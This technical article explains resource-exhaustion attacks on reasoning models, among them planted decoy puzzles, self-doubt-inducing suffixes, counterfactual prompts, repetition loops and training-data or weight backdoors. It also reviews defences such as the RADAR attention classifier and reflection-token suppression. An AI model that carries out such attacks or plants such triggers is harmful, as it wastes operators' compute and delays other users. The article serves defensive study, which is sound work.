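# Inference-time defences that suppress self-doubt and reflection in reasoning models

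## Reflection tokens and the attacks that multiply them

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ or OpenAI's o1, is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought before it answers. This chain of thought, or reasoning trace, may run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands. Tokens such as "Wait", "Hmm", "But" and "Alternatively" are called reflection tokens because they often begin a check of an earlier step or a change of approach. Such checks let a model correct its own mistakes, which is one reason long traces help on hard problems. They also take computing time, which costs money.

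An attacker can prolong a model's self-checks until it reaches its output limit. Inference-time defences look for reflection that has stopped helping while the model is still writing. They then either lower the logits of reflection tokens, which makes those tokens less likely, or reduce the attention weights on earlier text, which weakens its influence on what comes next.

### From logits to the next token

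A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it processes all the text so far, meaning the user's question and whatever the model has already written, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "So" with a logit of 2, "Wait" with 1 and "Therefore" with 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "Wait" would lower its probability to about 4% and raise those of "So" and "Therefore" to about 84% and 11%, even though their own logits stay the same.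 Generation stops when the software draws a special end token or the output reaches a limit set by the operator.

Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the computation. In every layer, the model scores how well the current position matches each earlier token, and another softmax turns those scores into attention weights. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one passage means less for the rest. If attention were spread evenly over a 100-token question and a 9,900-token trace, the question would get 1% of the total. Real attention is far from even, but a long trace does compete with the question for it.

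### Useful and useless checking

A model asked what 12 pens cost at three for £2 might produce this trace (invented here, like the next): "12 pens at £2 each is £24. Wait, £2 buys three pens, so I need four groups. That makes £8." The "Wait" begins a correction that changes the answer from wrong to right.

Another trace might read: "Twelve pens make four groups of three, so £8. Wait, is 12 divided by 3 really 4? Yes, so £8. Wait, could there be a discount for larger orders? The question mentions none, so £8." The first sentence completes the answer, and the rest is excessive reflection, meaning checking that no longer adds anything to the solution. Both traces use the word "Wait", so a defence that penalises it everywhere would also make the correction to £8 in the earlier trace less likely.

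*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful from excessive reflection more formally, using a classifier that sorts generations into four states. The first is a direct answer with no reflection. In effective reflection, the model makes a bounded run of corrections that contributes to the solution and ends in a definite answer. In excessive reflection, it keeps returning to similar issues after progress has stalled. In persistent looping, the extreme case, it repeats the same content until it reaches the output limit. These definitions are easy to apply to a finished trace, but a defence has to decide before anyone knows whether the current round of checking will end in an answer.

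In *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much ordinary overthinking comes from needless rechecking. They ran a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller model trained on the large one's outputs) on three sets of mathematics questions: GSM8K (school word problems), GSM8K-Zero (questions that need almost no calculation) and the harder MATH-500. A second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then separated traces of reasonable length from overlong ones and identified which overlong traces contained self-doubt, meaning repeated verification of something already correct.

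The judge marked more than 80% of traces as overthinking on all three sets, and 92% on GSM8K-Zero. Self-doubt varied much more, appearing in 5.9% of traces on GSM8K, 13.5% on GSM8K-Zero and 62% on MATH-500. Peng and colleagues conclude that self-doubt is one of the main causes of overthinking, but their figures support this only for MATH-500. On GSM8K, over nine in ten of the overlong traces were long for some other reason. MATH-500 traces also averaged 3,058 tokens against 551 on GSM8K, so self-doubt may be more common there partly because longer traces leave more room for rechecking. These results come from one model and one automated judge, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have misread some traces.

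They also offer an explanation, borrowed from social comparison theory in psychology: the model defers too much to the user and keeps checking in order to please. The evidence is indirect. A prompt that invites the model to challenge the user's question shortens most of its answers, but the experiments don't measure deference itself.

### Who attacks, who pays and what the defender can reach

Attacks that make models use more computation are older than reasoning models. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) trace them in *Chatter Attack* to the "sponge examples" of 2021, inputs that increased the energy use and delay of earlier neural networks. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites versions for models that process images. Reasoning models are easier targets because they already write at length and the right length varies widely between questions.

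The most direct attacker is a user, or a competitor posing as one, who sends a service requests that produce very long outputs. *ThinkTrap* covers this attack on hosted services whose internals the attacker cannot see. The attack also delays other customers, whose requests wait for the same hardware. An attacker can also act without contacting the service. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who plants text in a web page, document or code repository that an application will later retrieve. The user is innocent and asks an ordinary question.

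Who pays for the extra reasoning depends on the billing arrangement. Application developers commonly buy tokens from a model provider and charge their users a flat fee or nothing, so the developer absorbs the cost. Customers who pay by use are billed for the extra tokens, often without seeing the reasoning, because several providers hide the trace. Kumar and colleagues quote $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, a trace of 21,000 tokens costs about $5.70.

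Changing logits or attention weights requires control of the machine that runs the model, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume a defender on the service side who can read and modify attention during generation. A company that calls a closed model over the internet cannot do this, though it can cap the output or filter the documents it retrieves. In the planted-text scenario, the developer's and provider's interests conflict, because the developer pays for the extra tokens and the provider, who could install the defence, earns money from them.

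Some attacks need a full copy of the model, which anyone can get if the service runs an open-weight model. Others need only the ability to send queries and read the responses.

### What fills the extra text

Whether suppressing reflection could help against an attack depends partly on what the extra text contains. In a decoy attack, the extra text is real work on an irrelevant problem. Kumar and colleagues hide demanding puzzles in retrieved content. The model solves them in its trace and then answers the user's question correctly, so the user notices nothing wrong. Reasoning grew by a factor of 13 on FreshQA and 46 on SQuAD, two question-answering datasets, and by up to 17 when the decoys were in files that coding agents read. Problems that are harder for humans did not always produce longer reasoning. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad drew 8,923 reasoning tokens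 on average across three models, while a simple logic puzzle drew about 21,000. The attack doesn't depend on the model doubting a finished answer, so a defence aimed at reflection tokens may have little to suppress.

Counterfactual attacks target reflection. In *RECUR*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a model with a false claim about a question it can answer correctly. The trace then alternates between the fact and the false claim. They count a trace as over-reflective once it has reached the correct answer at least three times, which is a useful, concrete test for checking that no longer makes progress. Output grew by up to 11 times, and the serving system's token throughput fell by about 90%. *RECUR* treats looping as a stable form of overthinking, in which a trace enters a self-reinforcing pattern and never ends, whereas most overlong traces end by themselves.

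Questions with missing premises can cause similar waste even without an attacker. Fan and colleagues (2025) built versions of mathematics problems that lack necessary information, and Peng and colleagues ran their 32-billion-parameter model on them. With no special prompt, its responses averaged 1,249 tokens on the incomplete GSM8K problems, compared with 551 on the standard set, and it identified the gap in only 38.1% of cases. *Inducing Overthink* exploits this weakness in a denial-of-service attack that automates the search for incomplete or inconsistent inputs. Kumar and colleagues object that such an attack leaves visibly mangled questions, which a consistency check should catch.

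Repetition attacks don't rely on reasoning. Earlier methods tried to delay the end token, but an input has less control over when the output stops as the output gets longer. *LoopLLM* (2025) instead makes a model repeat itself until it reaches the maximum length. These loops have low entropy, which means nearly all the probability falls on a few candidate tokens at each step. The repeated text need not contain "Wait", and *LoopLLM* targets all kinds of language models, including those that don't write a reasoning trace.

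A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into the model itself before release and later switches on with a secret trigger. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues create one by tampering with fine-tuning data. Their triggered models wrote traces over 17 times longer on MATH-500 while mostly keeping the same answers. However, the attacker had to corrupt a sizeable share of the data, with tested shares ranging from 10% to 40%.

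Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) alter the model's weights directly in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. Their "Deadlock Attack" makes "Wait", "But" and similar tokens far more likely at the end of each reasoning step, where the model would otherwise move on. Every triggered generation reached the output limit across four models and three benchmarks. The attack stopped working when converted into ordinary text, so it needs a tampered model that a victim downloads and deploys. The victim has full access to the weights and can install any defence, but does not know the trigger.

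### Induced self-doubt

Chatter Attack is the clearest test case for defences against excessive reflection because it is designed almost solely to induce self-doubt. A short string added to the user's question makes the model open its trace with a doubting phrase and then keep re-examining its work. Miao and colleagues tested the attack on three open-weight models: a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 (R1-7B), QwQ-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They limited output to 16,384 tokens and used 100 questions from each dataset below.

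| Model and dataset | Mean output tokens, normal → attacked | Growth | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-7B, GSM8K | 423.5 → 13,345.8 | 31.5× | 99.4% → 70.4% |
| R1-7B, MATH-500 | 1,270.6 → 9,577.8 | 7.5× | 92.5% → 16.4% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 991.4 → 3,298.4 | 3.3× | 99.5% → 76.3% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 3,007.0 → 5,303.3 | 1.8× | 94.4% → 61.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | 253.0 → 1,980.3 | 7.8× | 97.8% → 71.2% |
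| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 389.9 → 1,893.0 | 4.9× | 81.3% → 52.0% |

The 31.5-fold increase cited in the abstract is the top of a wide range and comes from R1-7B, the smallest of the three models, on GSM8K. gpt-oss-20b normally writes even less on that dataset, yet its output grew only 7.8-fold, so short normal answers do not explain the R1-7B figure. A version of the attack that needs no access to the model's internals increased R1-7B's output on GSM8K 18.5-fold. More random sampling weakened the attack. When the researchers raised the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.6 to 1.0, the mean attacked output fell from 13,345.8 to 8,356 tokens.

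Miao and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to responses that hit the 16,384-token limit before giving an answer, but this cannot explain all of the loss for gpt-oss-20b. Its responses on GSM8K averaged 1,980 tokens, so at most 12% of them could have reached the limit, yet accuracy fell by almost 27 percentage points. The added string must therefore have led the model to wrong answers in many responses that ended normally, and a defence that only shortens the trace would not necessarily correct those answers.

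To estimate the effect on other users, the researchers set up their own R1-7B service on a single graphics processor and sent it 20 requests a minute. When 10% of the requests carried the attack, the wait for the first token grew two to three times, generation speed dropped from about 80 tokens a second to under 60, and unfinished requests piled up in memory. This is plausible because total output roughly quadruples if one request in ten produces 31.5 times the usual text. Even 1% attack traffic caused visible fluctuations. A commercial provider with many processors would have more spare capacity than this small simulation, but would also receive more requests.

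Miao and colleagues used a version of the attack trained only to produce the opening phrase, and measured how much attention the tokens just after each "Wait" or "Alternatively" gave to that phrase. Late in the trace, this attention stayed higher in successful attacks than in failed ones. This is the finding most relevant to attention-based defences, but it is a correlation. The phrase may sustain the doubt, or a trace already full of doubt may draw attention back to similar words.

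They then trained the added string to strengthen this attention and, separately, to raise the entropy of the model's predictions. Repetition loops lower entropy, so a detector tuned to low entropy would probably miss this attack. On GSM8K with R1-7B, the doubting phrase alone produced 8,088 tokens on average, 19 times the normal length. Adding the attention objective raised this to 9,282 and adding the entropy objective raised it to 9,546, with overlapping margins of error, while adding both produced 13,346. Attention to the opening phrase therefore appears to amplify an effect that is large without it. The comparison changes how the attacker trains the string but doesn't intervene on the model's attention during generation, so it doesn't show how much shorter the trace would become if the model attended less to those first words.

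## Detecting excessive reflection during generation

The detectors of excessive reflection that use the least compute look for particular words in the text alone. Others estimate how certain the reasoning model already is of its answer, measure how it distributes its attention, or have a second model assess its reasoning.

### Word lists

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, compiled a list of reflection words for NoWait, a method that stops a model from writing them. They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition for school students, split the traces at blank lines and kept what they describe as the 15 most frequent words, though the published list has 17. Some, such as "hmm", "oh", "maybe" and "alternatively", signal hesitation or a change of approach, and a few, such as "verify"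 and "double-check", refer to checking. Others are everyday words, including "but", "now", "another" and "any". The list omits "the", so frequency can't have been the only criterion, and someone must also have judged which common words signal reflection.

A vocabulary has no single entry for a word. It may hold separate tokens for "wait", "Wait", "WAIT" and "wait" with a space in front. For each model, NoWait therefore searches the whole vocabulary $V$ for tokens whose text contains a word from the list $K$:

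$$K_{\text{tokens}} = \{v \in V : \text{some word in } K \text{ is a substring of } v\}$$

The researchers then remove unsuitable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". This step matters because "any" also occurs in "many" and "company", "now" in "know", and "but" in "attribute". The search can also miss relevant words. If a tokeniser splits "Alternatively" into "Altern" and "atively", neither piece contains a listed word.

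A list like this treats the first "Wait" in a trace the same as the hundredth. It also matches ordinary uses such as "any integer" or "another five apples", and it misses reflection phrased in other words. In one of NoWait's examples, a model answering a question about a pendulum changes course with "Let me think differently", which contains nothing on the list. The list also misses "Okay, so I need to add a twist", an opening that Chatter Attack induces. It does cover the five words that Chatter Attack's training objective uses to find later moments of doubt: "wait", "alternatively", "but", "however" and "hmm".

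A model can also keep checking its work when the listed words are blocked. Wang and colleagues compared two traces by Qwen3-32B on the same competition problem. In the normal trace, the model derived essentially the same algebra five times. With the words blocked, it still rejected a false root and substituted its solution into both original equations. A detector that relies on these words may therefore miss reflection, whether useful or not.

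### Counts, repetition and judge models

The software can keep a running count of reflection tokens and act when the count reaches a limit. In the two traces about the price of pens, a limit of two would flag the useless checking but not the correction. But a long proof may need a dozen genuine corrections, so a fixed limit penalises hard problems. Dividing the count by the length of the trace would help, though it could miss an attack in which a long new derivation follows each "Wait".

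Miao and colleagues tested a defence that aborted a request once either its count of self-doubt markers or its length became too high. In their simulated service, one request in ten carried the black-box version of Chatter Attack. The defence raised the number of requests running at once from 17.4 to 26.0, compared with 2.2 when there was no attack. They attribute this to later attack requests taking up the freed capacity. That could bring the load back to 17.4 but doesn't explain a rise above it, because new requests arrived on a fixed schedule. The test is also weak evidence about counting markers, because the defence used length as well and there are no figures for how many attacks it caught.

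Other detectors check for repeated text. The one in this simulation flagged an output if repeats made up more than half of its 4-grams (sequences of four words or tokens), or if file compression shrank it to less than a tenth of its size. It flagged only ten outputs in the whole test, a hit rate below 5%. Chatter Attack makes a model revisit the same ideas in new words, so its outputs contain little literal repetition. Such a detector would be much better suited to LoopLLM's repetitive output.

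A judge model can in principle recognise the same argument in different words. Miao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, classify each trace as overthinking or normal. It missed up to 65.6% of attack traces, which the researchers attribute to induced doubt resembling legitimate long reasoning. The judge also classified only finished traces, after an attack request had already used 10,000 to 15,000 output tokens on average. Its benefit came from blocking an account for ten minutes after three flagged outputs. At the worst miss rate, an account would send about nine attack requests on average before its third flag.

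An operator could instead run the judge on unfinished traces. Each run would have to process everything written so far, and the judge would have less evidence of whether the checking would be useful.

### How RADAR labels reasoning

RADAR (Reasoning-state Analysis via Dynamic Attention Responses) is the four-state classifier from *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, published in September 2026. It uses the model's attention weights rather than the meaning of the text. To label example traces for training, Zhang and colleagues defined the four states with rules.

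The rules depend on counting reflection episodes. An episode is a continuous passage in which the model verifies, revises, challenges or restarts an earlier conclusion. Several sentences with the same purpose count as one episode, and a new one begins only after the model has returned to solving the problem or started to question something else.

| State | Reflection episodes | Further conditions |
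|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0 | One forward path to a definite answer |
| Effective reflection | 1 to 5 | The episodes make progress and the trace reaches a definite answer |
| Excessive reflection | More than 5 | Checking continues after a complete candidate solution and returns to similar issues |
| Persistent looping | Any number | The trace hits the output limit and has a repetition score of at least 2 |

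Progress means adding a constraint, correcting a step, changing an intermediate conclusion or supplying new evidence. The label does not depend on whether the final answer is right. The repetition score compares the most common sequence of two, three or four tokens, as a share of the trace, with the average for normal traces. A score of 2 means that the share is twice that average. A trace that meets the conditions for both looping and excessive reflection is labelled as looping.

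In one example of excessive reflection, a model given a RECUR prompt about bandages at a nurses' station set up the same equations repeatedly and reached the 16,384-token limit without an answer. The trace did not count as a loop because the wording kept changing.

The rules produced a first label, a language model checked it, and people made the final decision. Human judgement is needed because the episode count and the progress condition can conflict. For example, three checks that make no progress fit neither effective nor excessive reflection, and neither do seven useful ones. Zhang and colleagues defend the boundary of five as a way to make labels reproducible, and don't claim to have measured the point at which checking stops helping. Even their example of effective reflection is borderline. The model considers an alternative while answering a question about magnetic poles and confirms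 its original view, which counts as progress under the rules only if the second look supplied new support.

### Two measurements of attention

Prompt Attention Share (PAS) is the proportion of the current token's attention that falls on the user's prompt. For a prompt of $p$ tokens and a total length so far of $s$, it averages this proportion over the model's $L$ layers:

$$\text{PAS}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{p} A^{(l)}_{s,j}$$

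Here $A^{(l)}_{s,j}$ is the attention weight from the current position to token $j$ in layer $l$. This version follows the paper's verbal definition. The printed formula instead sums attention on the generated tokens, but other results in the paper rule that reading out. An appendix reports a length-adjusted PAS, the measured share divided by the share that evenly spread attention would produce, of 44.25 after 4,000 generated tokens. That value is possible for attention on a prompt of up to about 90 tokens, whereas attention on generated text could reach it only if the prompt had about 173,000 tokens.

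The mix-up makes almost no difference to classification, because the two shares add up to 1 and a rise in one is an equal fall in the other. It does affect the explanation of looping. The main text describes attention shifting towards recently generated text, while the appendix describes GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the five models tested, as fixing on tokens in the prompt. Anyone designing a defence that changes attention needs to know which description is correct.

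The other measurement, Cross-context Token Similarity (CTS), uses tokens that occur in both the prompt and the generated text. For each such token $v$, it compares $q_P(v)$, the token's share of all attention to the prompt, with $q_G(v)$, its share of all attention to the generated text:

$$\text{CTS}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|q_P^{(l)}(v) - q_G^{(l)}(v)\right|\right]$$

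Suppose "pens" and "three" are the only shared tokens in the pen problem. In one layer, they receive 30% and 20% of the attention to the prompt, and 10% and 50% of the attention to the generated text. The differences are 20 and 30 percentage points, and half their sum is 25 points, or 0.25. Subtracting this from 1 gives the layer a CTS of 0.75. A CTS of 1 means the shared tokens get the same shares of attention in the prompt and the generated text.

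The formula ignores attention to tokens that occur in only one of the two places. If no tokens overlap, CTS is exactly 1, the value for perfect similarity. Zhang and colleagues report that this never happened in their experiments. But a trace that gives very little attention to shared tokens could look normal on this measure for nearly the same reason.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mean CTS was 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, against 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for looping. Normal traces still had CTS in roughly the benign range at their last recorded step, so the ending of a trace doesn't explain the low values. On GLM-4.7-Flash, looping traces had a mean CTS of 0.75, close to the 0.81 for effective reflection, so CTS alone would have missed many of them. Length-adjusted PAS separated the two harmful states on that model: it stayed near 1.10 in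 excessive reflection but rose to 44.25 in loops.

### From measurements to a prediction

RADAR condenses the history of a trace into three numbers: the slope of a straight line fitted to PAS over time, a summary of CTS so far, and the logarithm of the number of tokens generated. The formula for the CTS summary takes the maximum, but the paper describes it as an average in the text and a mean in an appendix. The mean is much more likely to be correct, because the paper has the same mismatch for another quantity it describes as an average. A running maximum also can never fall, so it would be slow to register a trace that starts normally and then goes wrong.

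The classifier rescales each number by its mean and spread in the training data. It then computes a weighted sum for each state and converts the four sums into probabilities with softmax, the function that also converts logits:

$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot z + b_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{w_{c'} \cdot z + b_{c'}}}$$

In this formula, $z$ holds the three rescaled numbers, while $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant for state $c$. The classifier has only 16 fitted values. During training, errors on rare states count for more so that common states don't dominate. The classifier first runs when the prompt and trace together reach 256 tokens, then again each time that length doubles. A confident prediction of excessive reflection or looping triggers changes to the model's attention.

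The training examples include unfinished traces, each with the label of the complete trace it came from. RADAR therefore predicts the label of the complete trace. It may label the first hundred tokens as excessive reflection even if they contain none, and this is correct under its training objective if the complete trace has that label.

### Classification accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested RADAR on five models and nine sources of prompts, five containing ordinary questions and four containing attacks or questions with missing premises. Accuracy averaged 89.8% but was far lower for some groups.

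| Test traces | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Econometrics questions | 48% | 68% | 50% | 68% | 52% |
| Successful RECUR attacks | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | none |
| Failed RECUR attacks | none | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Failed LoopLLM attacks | 33.3% | 85% | 100% | 100% | none |
| All traces | 92.0% | 89.9% | 84.3% | 88.8% | 93.8% |

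The econometrics questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. On the other four sets of ordinary questions, accuracy was between 96% and 100% for every model. Zhang and colleagues chose econometrics as a source of effective reflection and appear to label all its normal traces as effective reflection. If so, a trace in which the model never reconsidered anything would count as an error when RADAR classified it as direct answering. This probably explains part of the result on R1-Llama-8B, where direct answering received the highest average confidence. Confusing direct answering with effective reflection does little harm, since neither triggers the defence. The published figures don't show how many of the other errors were false triggers.

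The average is harder to interpret because some test prompts come from the same sources as the training data. Each state has its own training source: GSM8K for direct answering, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA for effective reflection, RECUR for excessive reflection and LoopLLM for looping. A classifier could score well on new prompts from these sources by learning to tell the sources apart. Results on unfamiliar sources are better evidence. Among these, RADAR did well on world history, and on questions with missing premises it correctly identified every successful attack as looping.

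### Are the failed RECUR attacks errors?

No RECUR attack drove GLM-4.7-Flash into a loop, so Zhang and colleagues changed the labels of all the resulting traces back to benign. RADAR still classified every one as excessive reflection, with an average confidence of 86.0%. They argue that this was not simply a failure, because RADAR had detected an internal pattern of excessive reflection that never developed into a loop.

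Their example supports their claim. The prompt is a question about why a bag of chocolate bars and candied apples weighs 1,937 grams. The model correctly calculates 2,600 grams, then considers whether the user miscopied a number, whether there are fewer apples or bars, whether the bag itself has weight, and so on. It stops by itself after 2,583 tokens. Most readers would call this excessive. It is less clear whether the output contains more than five episodes, because the guesses are all attempts to explain the wrong total, but each concerns a different detail.

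The test labels follow a different rule from the training labels. The training definition of excessive reflection explicitly excludes loops, but in testing, an attack that produces no loop gets a benign label, even if the model generates thousands of tokens of pointless checking. Flagging these cases is a false trigger for a defender who wants to prevent loops, but may often be correct for one who wants to prevent waste. One published example isn't enough to establish how often.

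The scoring is also inconsistent. Failed RECUR attacks count as 0% correct on QwQ-32B and Qwen3.6-27B but as 100% correct on GLM-4.7-Flash, although excessive reflection had the highest average confidence on all three. The GLM-4.7-Flash percentages are consistent with nine groups of 25 traces, and with groups of that size, its overall accuracy of 93.8% is possible only if the failed RECUR attacks count as correct. Counting them as errors would lower its accuracy to 82.7% and the five-model average to about 87.5%. Accepting excessive reflection as a correct label for these attacks on every model would instead raise the other models' scores.

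A less favourable explanation than Zhang and colleagues' is that RADAR may have learned how a model attends to RECUR's misleading prompts, whether or not excessive checking follows, because every training example of excessive reflection came from RECUR. RADAR classified at least 85% of failed LoopLLM attacks as benign on three of the four models that had any, which suggests that its looping label depends on what the model does and not just on the type of prompt. However, it still labelled most failed RECUR attacks as excessive reflection. Testing RADAR on concise, correct answers to RECUR prompts would help to separate the two explanations, as would testing it on excessive reflection from an unrelated source.

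### Does the classifier mainly measure length?

One of RADAR's three inputs is the length of the trace, and successful attacks usually produce much longer traces than normal answers have. A classifier could therefore reach high accuracy by treating long traces as harmful and making little use of attention.

Zhang and colleagues reply that normal reasoning is long too. Traces from the sources of effective reflection averaged between 1,528 and 2,702 tokens, depending on the model. RADAR's combined probability for the two harmful states first reached 50% earlier than that, after 61 to 997 tokens on average, depending on the attack. They conclude that length is informative but does not by itself determine the prediction.

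This shows that the classifier uses more than length, but it may still rely heavily on length. When Zhang and colleagues test different thresholds, they score each trace at its last checkpoint. If the accuracy figures were calculated the same way, RADAR had to distinguish normal traces of one or two thousand tokens from attack traces, many of which were near the 16,000-token limit. Length alone would separate most of those. Length would help less in telling excessive reflection from looping. A classifier trained only on length, or RADAR retrained without it, would show how much the attention measurements add, but they report neither.

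The early detections are the best evidence that attention contributes to detection, but they also strengthen the suspicion about RECUR prompts. On successful RECUR attacks, the harmful probability reached 50% after 75 tokens on average. A trace that short has almost no room for six separate reflection episodes, so the warning must come mainly from how the model attends to the request at the start. This early signal would be valuable if other attacks produced the same pattern, but the tests did not include Chatter Attack or OVERTHINK's decoy puzzles.

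## Making reflection words less likely to be generated

An operator can make reflection words less likely by lowering their logits during generation, without retraining the model. NoWait effectively bans a list of these words throughout generation. Other methods subtract a fixed amount from the logits, act only at certain points in the reasoning trace, or first estimate how certain the model is of its answer.

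### A ban on every listed word

NoWait starts from a fixed set of tokens, $K_{\text{tokens}}$, which contain its reflection words. At each step, the software overwrites the logits of these tokens before it applies softmax:

$$\hat{z}_v = \begin{cases} -M & \text{if } v \in K_{\text{tokens}} \\ z_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is a very large number, so $e^{-M}$ is practically zero and the software never samples a listed token. NoWait has no detector or trigger threshold.

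Suppose a model has just finished a calculation and only three tokens could come next: "Wait" with a logit of 2.0, "So" with 1.5 and "Final" with 1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 2.72, which add up to 14.59, so "Wait" has a probability of 7.39/14.59, or about 0.51. A penalty of 2 lowers its logit to 0 and its exponential to 1. The total falls to 8.20, and the probability of "Wait" falls to 1/8.20, or about 0.12. A ban removes "Wait" from the total, so its probability is 0.

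| Change to the logit of "Wait" | "Wait" | "So" | "Final" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Penalty of 2 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Ban | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

"So" remains about 1.65 times as likely as "Final" in every row. The probability that "Wait" loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, and nothing in the calculation favours tokens that end the reasoning. If the second candidate had been "Let", as the start of "Let me double-check", the ban would have made "Let" the most likely next token.

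A penalty of $\alpha$ divides a token's odds by $e^{\alpha}$, so its effect depends on how likely the token was. A penalty of 2 cuts the probability of "Wait" from 0.51 to 0.12, but only from 0.99 to 0.93. An attack that makes "Wait" almost certain can therefore overcome a moderate penalty, but not a ban. Wang and colleagues describe NoWait as raising the threshold for self-reflection. That description would fit a penalty better than a ban, because a ban removes "Wait" whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.01. Under a ban, the model can still check its work only if it can begin the check with other words.

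### Certainty-guided suppression

*Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces CGRS, a method that bans reflection words more often when the model is more certain of its answer and so has less reason to check it. The banned words include "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", along with their spelling variants.

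Whenever the model writes a paragraph break, the software copies the text so far, adds a phrase that announces the final answer, and lets the model complete it. This probe produces a tentative answer $a$ of $n$ tokens and leaves the real trace unchanged. For each token of the tentative answer, the software computes the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, $\log |V|$, if all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The certainty score compares the average entropy with that maximum:

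$$C = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_{a_i})}{\log |V|}$$

A threshold $\delta$, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.9, then turns the score into a probability of suppression:

$$p = \max\left(0, \frac{C - \delta}{1 - \delta}\right)$$

Until the next paragraph break, the software makes a fresh random draw before each token and applies the ban with probability $p$. In outline:

```
p = 0
repeat until the output ends:
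    z = logits for the next token
    with probability p:
        set z to a large negative number for every reflection token
    draw the next token from softmax(z) and add it to the text
    if the model has just written a paragraph break:
        a = tentative answer, written on a copy of the text
        C = 1 - (average entropy of a) / log(vocabulary size)
        p = max(0, (C - delta) / (1 - delta))
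```

The certainty score is less demanding than it looks. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size that Qwen models use, $\log |V|$ is about 11.9. The formulas then give these values for some invented answers:

| Tentative answer | $C$ | $p$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every token certain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five tokens, one split evenly between two options | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| One token, split evenly between two options | 0.942 | 0.42 |
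| One token, split evenly between three options | 0.908 | 0.08 |
| One token, split evenly between four options | 0.884 | 0 |

A model that gives two answers equal probability still gets a certainty score of 0.942, because the formula compares its uncertainty with an even spread over the whole vocabulary, which hardly ever occurs. Averaging over tokens makes this worse. If a model is certain of four digits of a five-digit answer but split evenly between two values for the fifth, CGRS bans reflection tokens 88% of the time, even though a check would be very useful.

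Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the eighth term of a geometric sequence. A 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 reached a certainty score of 0.926 partway through the arithmetic. Without CGRS, it found the correct answer, 243/625, then wrote "Wait a second" and checked everything again. With CGRS, it stopped after the answer. But a score of 0.926 gives $p = 0.26$, which leaves "Wait" available at about three tokens in four and, in the three-token example, would lower its probability only from 0.51 to 0.37. The model wrote more paragraphs before the point where the recheck began, so a later, higher score may have prevented the recheck. The difference could also be due to chance, since two runs of the same model can differ without any intervention.

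A comparison on 40 competition problems is better evidence that certainty matters. Banning reflection words with a fixed probability of 0.25 lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points, whereas CGRS shortened the traces slightly more without lowering accuracy.

The probe suits questions with a short, definite answer. A request for an essay or a computer program has no such answer, so it is unclear what the score would measure. Questions with missing premises are known to produce long and useless checking, but if the model never settles on an answer, $C$ may stay low and CGRS may never intervene. When the model is confident in a wrong answer, CGRS makes a correction less likely. A repetition loop without paragraph breaks would never trigger another probe, so $p$ would keep its last value.

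### Penalties against switching too soon

Most penalties on reflection words come from research on accuracy, and some have little to do with shortening traces. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (January 2025) introduced the thought-switching penalty (TIP) to correct "underthinking", in which a model abandons a promising approach before working it out. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview tried 25 approaches to one problem. The first, which took 411 tokens, could have led to the answer, but the model spent another 7,270 tokens on other approaches and ended with a guess. Across three sets of difficult questions, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one approach that a judge model rated as capable of reaching the right answer.

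TIP lowers the logits of words such as "alternatively" for a limited time after each new approach begins:

$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha \quad \text{for } v \in S, \text{ while } k < \beta$$

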